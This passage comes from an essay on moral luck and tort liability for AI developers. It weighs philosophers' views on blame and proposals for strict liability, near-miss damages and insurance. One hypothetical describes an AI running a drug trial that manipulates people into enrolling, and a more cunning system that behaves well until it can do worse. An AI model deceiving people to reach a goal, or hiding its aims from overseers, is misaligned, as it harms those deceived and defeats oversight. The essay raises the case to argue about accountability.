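The Control Principle implies that we should judge the two laboratories alike, since only luck separates them. But almost everyone would be far angrier with Maple. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this problem "moral luck" in a pair of papers in the 1970s. In one of Nagel's examples, a lorry driver has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and the brakes fail, he will blame himself for the death, but if the road is empty, he has only been slightly careless. Nagel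 thought that we are committed both to the Control Principle and to judgments that violate it, and suspected that the problem has no solution.

Luck also affects which choices people face. Nagel noted that some Nazi collaborators might have led harmless lives if their employers had sent them to Argentina in 1929. Similarly, most people never have to decide whether to work on transformative AI, because they lack the talent for it or live in the wrong place. Some of those who condemn Colin would have taken his job if they could have got it. That should make them humbler about judging him, but it doesn't reduce the risks of the job.

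Nagel went further, arguing that nobody chooses the genes and upbringing that make her cautious or reckless, and that if every event has earlier causes, nobody ultimately controls even her own decisions. If we apply the Control Principle without limit, we can't judge anyone for anything. Colin can't rely on it in that form, because then he would also get no credit for the diseases his models cure.

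Williams was more interested in how it feels to have caused harm. He described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Other people may tell him, rightly, that he is not to blame, but we would think something was wrong with him if he felt no worse than a bystander. Williams called the driver's feeling "agent-regret" and thought it often includes a wish to make amends.

Philosophers who reject moral luck can explain much of our anger at Maple without agreeing that it deserves more blame than Larch. Michael Zimmerman distinguishes how much a person is responsible *for* from how responsible she is. On his view, Maple is responsible for a million deaths and Larch for none, but they are equally blameworthy because they took the same risk. We may also assume, without noticing, that a laboratory whose model killed people must have been less careful. Experiments by Markus Kneer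 and Edouard Machery support this explanation. People who compared two cases that differed only in their results tended to blame both agents equally. People who saw just one case blamed the agent more when the harm was worse, but almost entirely because they judged the agent to have been more negligent.

Michael Moore, by contrast, argues that people who do more harm really are more to blame, because this best explains why we feel more guilt when we do more harm and more resentment towards others who do. He also denies that "luck" ordinarily means everything outside a person's control. For example, a gunman who hits his target on a calm day was not lucky that no hurricane deflected the bullet. American law is mostly consistent with Moore's view and punishes murder more severely than attempted murder, though the Model Penal Code recommends the same punishment for some attempts as for the completed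 crimes.

Zimmerman's distinction seems the best way to treat the two laboratories. Larch's directors would be wrong to conclude from the disaster that they are better people than Maple's. But only Maple's directors have a million deaths to explain and make amends for.

### Blaming developers before anything happens

If Zimmerman is right, a developer who takes an unjustified gamble already deserves a fixed degree of blame, whatever the result. On Moore's view, she deserves some blame now and would deserve more after a disaster. On either view, critics can blame her before anyone is harmed. Nagel thought we can also say in advance how the verdict will depend on the result. If you leave a baby alone in a filling bath, you already know that you will have done something terrible if the baby drowns and something merely careless if it doesn't.

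Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to pursue his art and whose choice can be justified only if he becomes a great artist. Williams allowed that even a successful Gauguin might be unable to justify himself to the people he had abandoned. The head of an AI laboratory might likewise hope that a good outcome will justify her choice, but even then she might be unable to justify herself to people who never agreed to the gamble.

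The difference between Moore and Zimmerman matters less in the case of human extinction. On Moore's view, the developers would become much more blameworthy when the disaster happened, but nobody would be left to blame them and they would not be alive to feel guilty. They might still deserve the extra blame, as a murderer who died undetected might, but blame could no longer lead anyone to apologise, explain or do better. People who save serious criticism for actual harm would therefore, in practice, treat developers who caused extinction more leniently than a driver who caused a fatal crash.

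### Paying without being at fault

Agent-regret has something like a counterpart in law. In the 1860s, the English mill owner John Rylands paid contractors to build a reservoir. The water burst through old mine shafts he did not know about and flooded a neighbour's mine. Rylands had not been careless, but the House of Lords made him pay. The judges reasoned that someone who brings a thing onto his land that is likely to do damage if it escapes keeps it there at his own risk.

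Strict liability does not depend on fault. American courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite. The activity must be uncommon, and it must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care (quoted in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, 2024).

That article summarises a proposal by Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, to treat the training and release of advanced AI in the same way. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that ordinary negligence law is too narrow. If he ran someone over in a large car, a court would ask whether he had been speeding, texting or drinking, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the journey was worth the danger. Similarly, a court would ask whether an AI company had carried out the usual safety tests, but probably not whether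 it should have built the model at all. Under strict liability the company pays for the harm whether or not it was negligent, so it has a reason to consider whether to build the model in the first place.

It can be fair to make people pay for harm even if they deserve no blame for it. Suppose that Edward, who studied the danger honestly, runs a company whose model injures 50 people in a way that no test would have revealed. He did nothing wrong, but he chose to do something unusually risky and hoped to profit from it, while the victims had no say, so it is fairer for his company to bear the cost than for them to. Payment doesn't remove blame either. If Colin's company had injured the same people by ignoring a known danger, it would still have been reckless even if it compensated them all in full.

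Courts may not accept Weil's argument. In *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI companies under current law. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) wants courts to apply strict liability to incidents like OpenAI's, but admits that it has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, not stolen data.

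A more radical proposal, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, would treat a company as if it had done whatever its AI did. If a law requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it, even if nobody at the company did. This might be a sensible way to decide who pays, but it would be an unfair way to decide who deserves punishment, because it would convict people of intending something that only their machine intended.

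### Charging for near misses

Strict liability cannot deal with the largest disasters on its own. Weil points out that even a million deaths, let alone human extinction, would bankrupt any company and exhaust its insurance. A disaster ten times larger than one that would ruin the company would cost it nothing more.

Weil's solution is to charge companies for near misses. He imagines an AI running a drug trial that can't find enough volunteers, so it manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and could sue for their injuries. But the AI has also shown that it will deceive people to reach a goal, and a more cunning system might have behaved well until it could do something much worse. Weil would therefore let the court add punitive damages on top of compensation, to reflect the larger disaster the company risked.

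The size of the charge depends on how common near misses are. If there are 1,000 for every catastrophe, a company that pays a thousandth of the cost of a catastrophe each time will, on average, pay for the whole risk it creates. If there are only ten, each payment has to be a tenth of the cost, which may be more than any company has. Suppose a company and its insurers could pay at most $100 billion for one incident. Payments for 1,000 near misses would then cover a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. If we value each life at $10 million, human extinction would cost 800 times that much, even without counting future generations. Weil's method therefore can't make a company bear the full cost of risking extinction. It could still do a lot of good, because the prospect of losing $100 billion over a fairly small accident would make most boards more careful.

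Current American law does not allow such charges. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have never based them on a disaster that did not happen. Weil thinks legislatures would probably have to change this. Because his argument is about deterrence, he would charge even a company that had taken every reasonable precaution, and in that case the word "punitive" is misleading. The money is also hard to see as repair for the risk, because it would normally go to the people who sued rather than to the billions of others who were in danger.

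Near misses are partly a matter of luck too. If Maple has one and Larch does not, Maple pays a large sum and Larch pays nothing, even though they took the same risk. Weil would also require companies to buy insurance that costs more as their models become more dangerous. This is fairer in this respect, because both laboratories would pay for the risk whatever happened. An insurer could also stop a company from training a model by refusing to cover it.

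Ramakrishnan raises the most troubling objection in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their models, although society relies heavily on them to do so. Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule, partly because it takes more account of the benefits that AI brings to people who never pay for it. But if a model did something closely analogous to a serious crime, Ramakrishnan would let a jury hear the case without further proof that the company had been careless.

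Weil acknowledges a related danger, that companies might learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. He would therefore allow the extra damages only where the precautions that would have prevented the small harm would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. He thinks governments may need to approve AI systems before release, as they do with new medicines, if near misses prove rare. Ramakrishnan thinks outside experts urgently need the power to check how developers investigate and reduce the dangers, however common near misses are.
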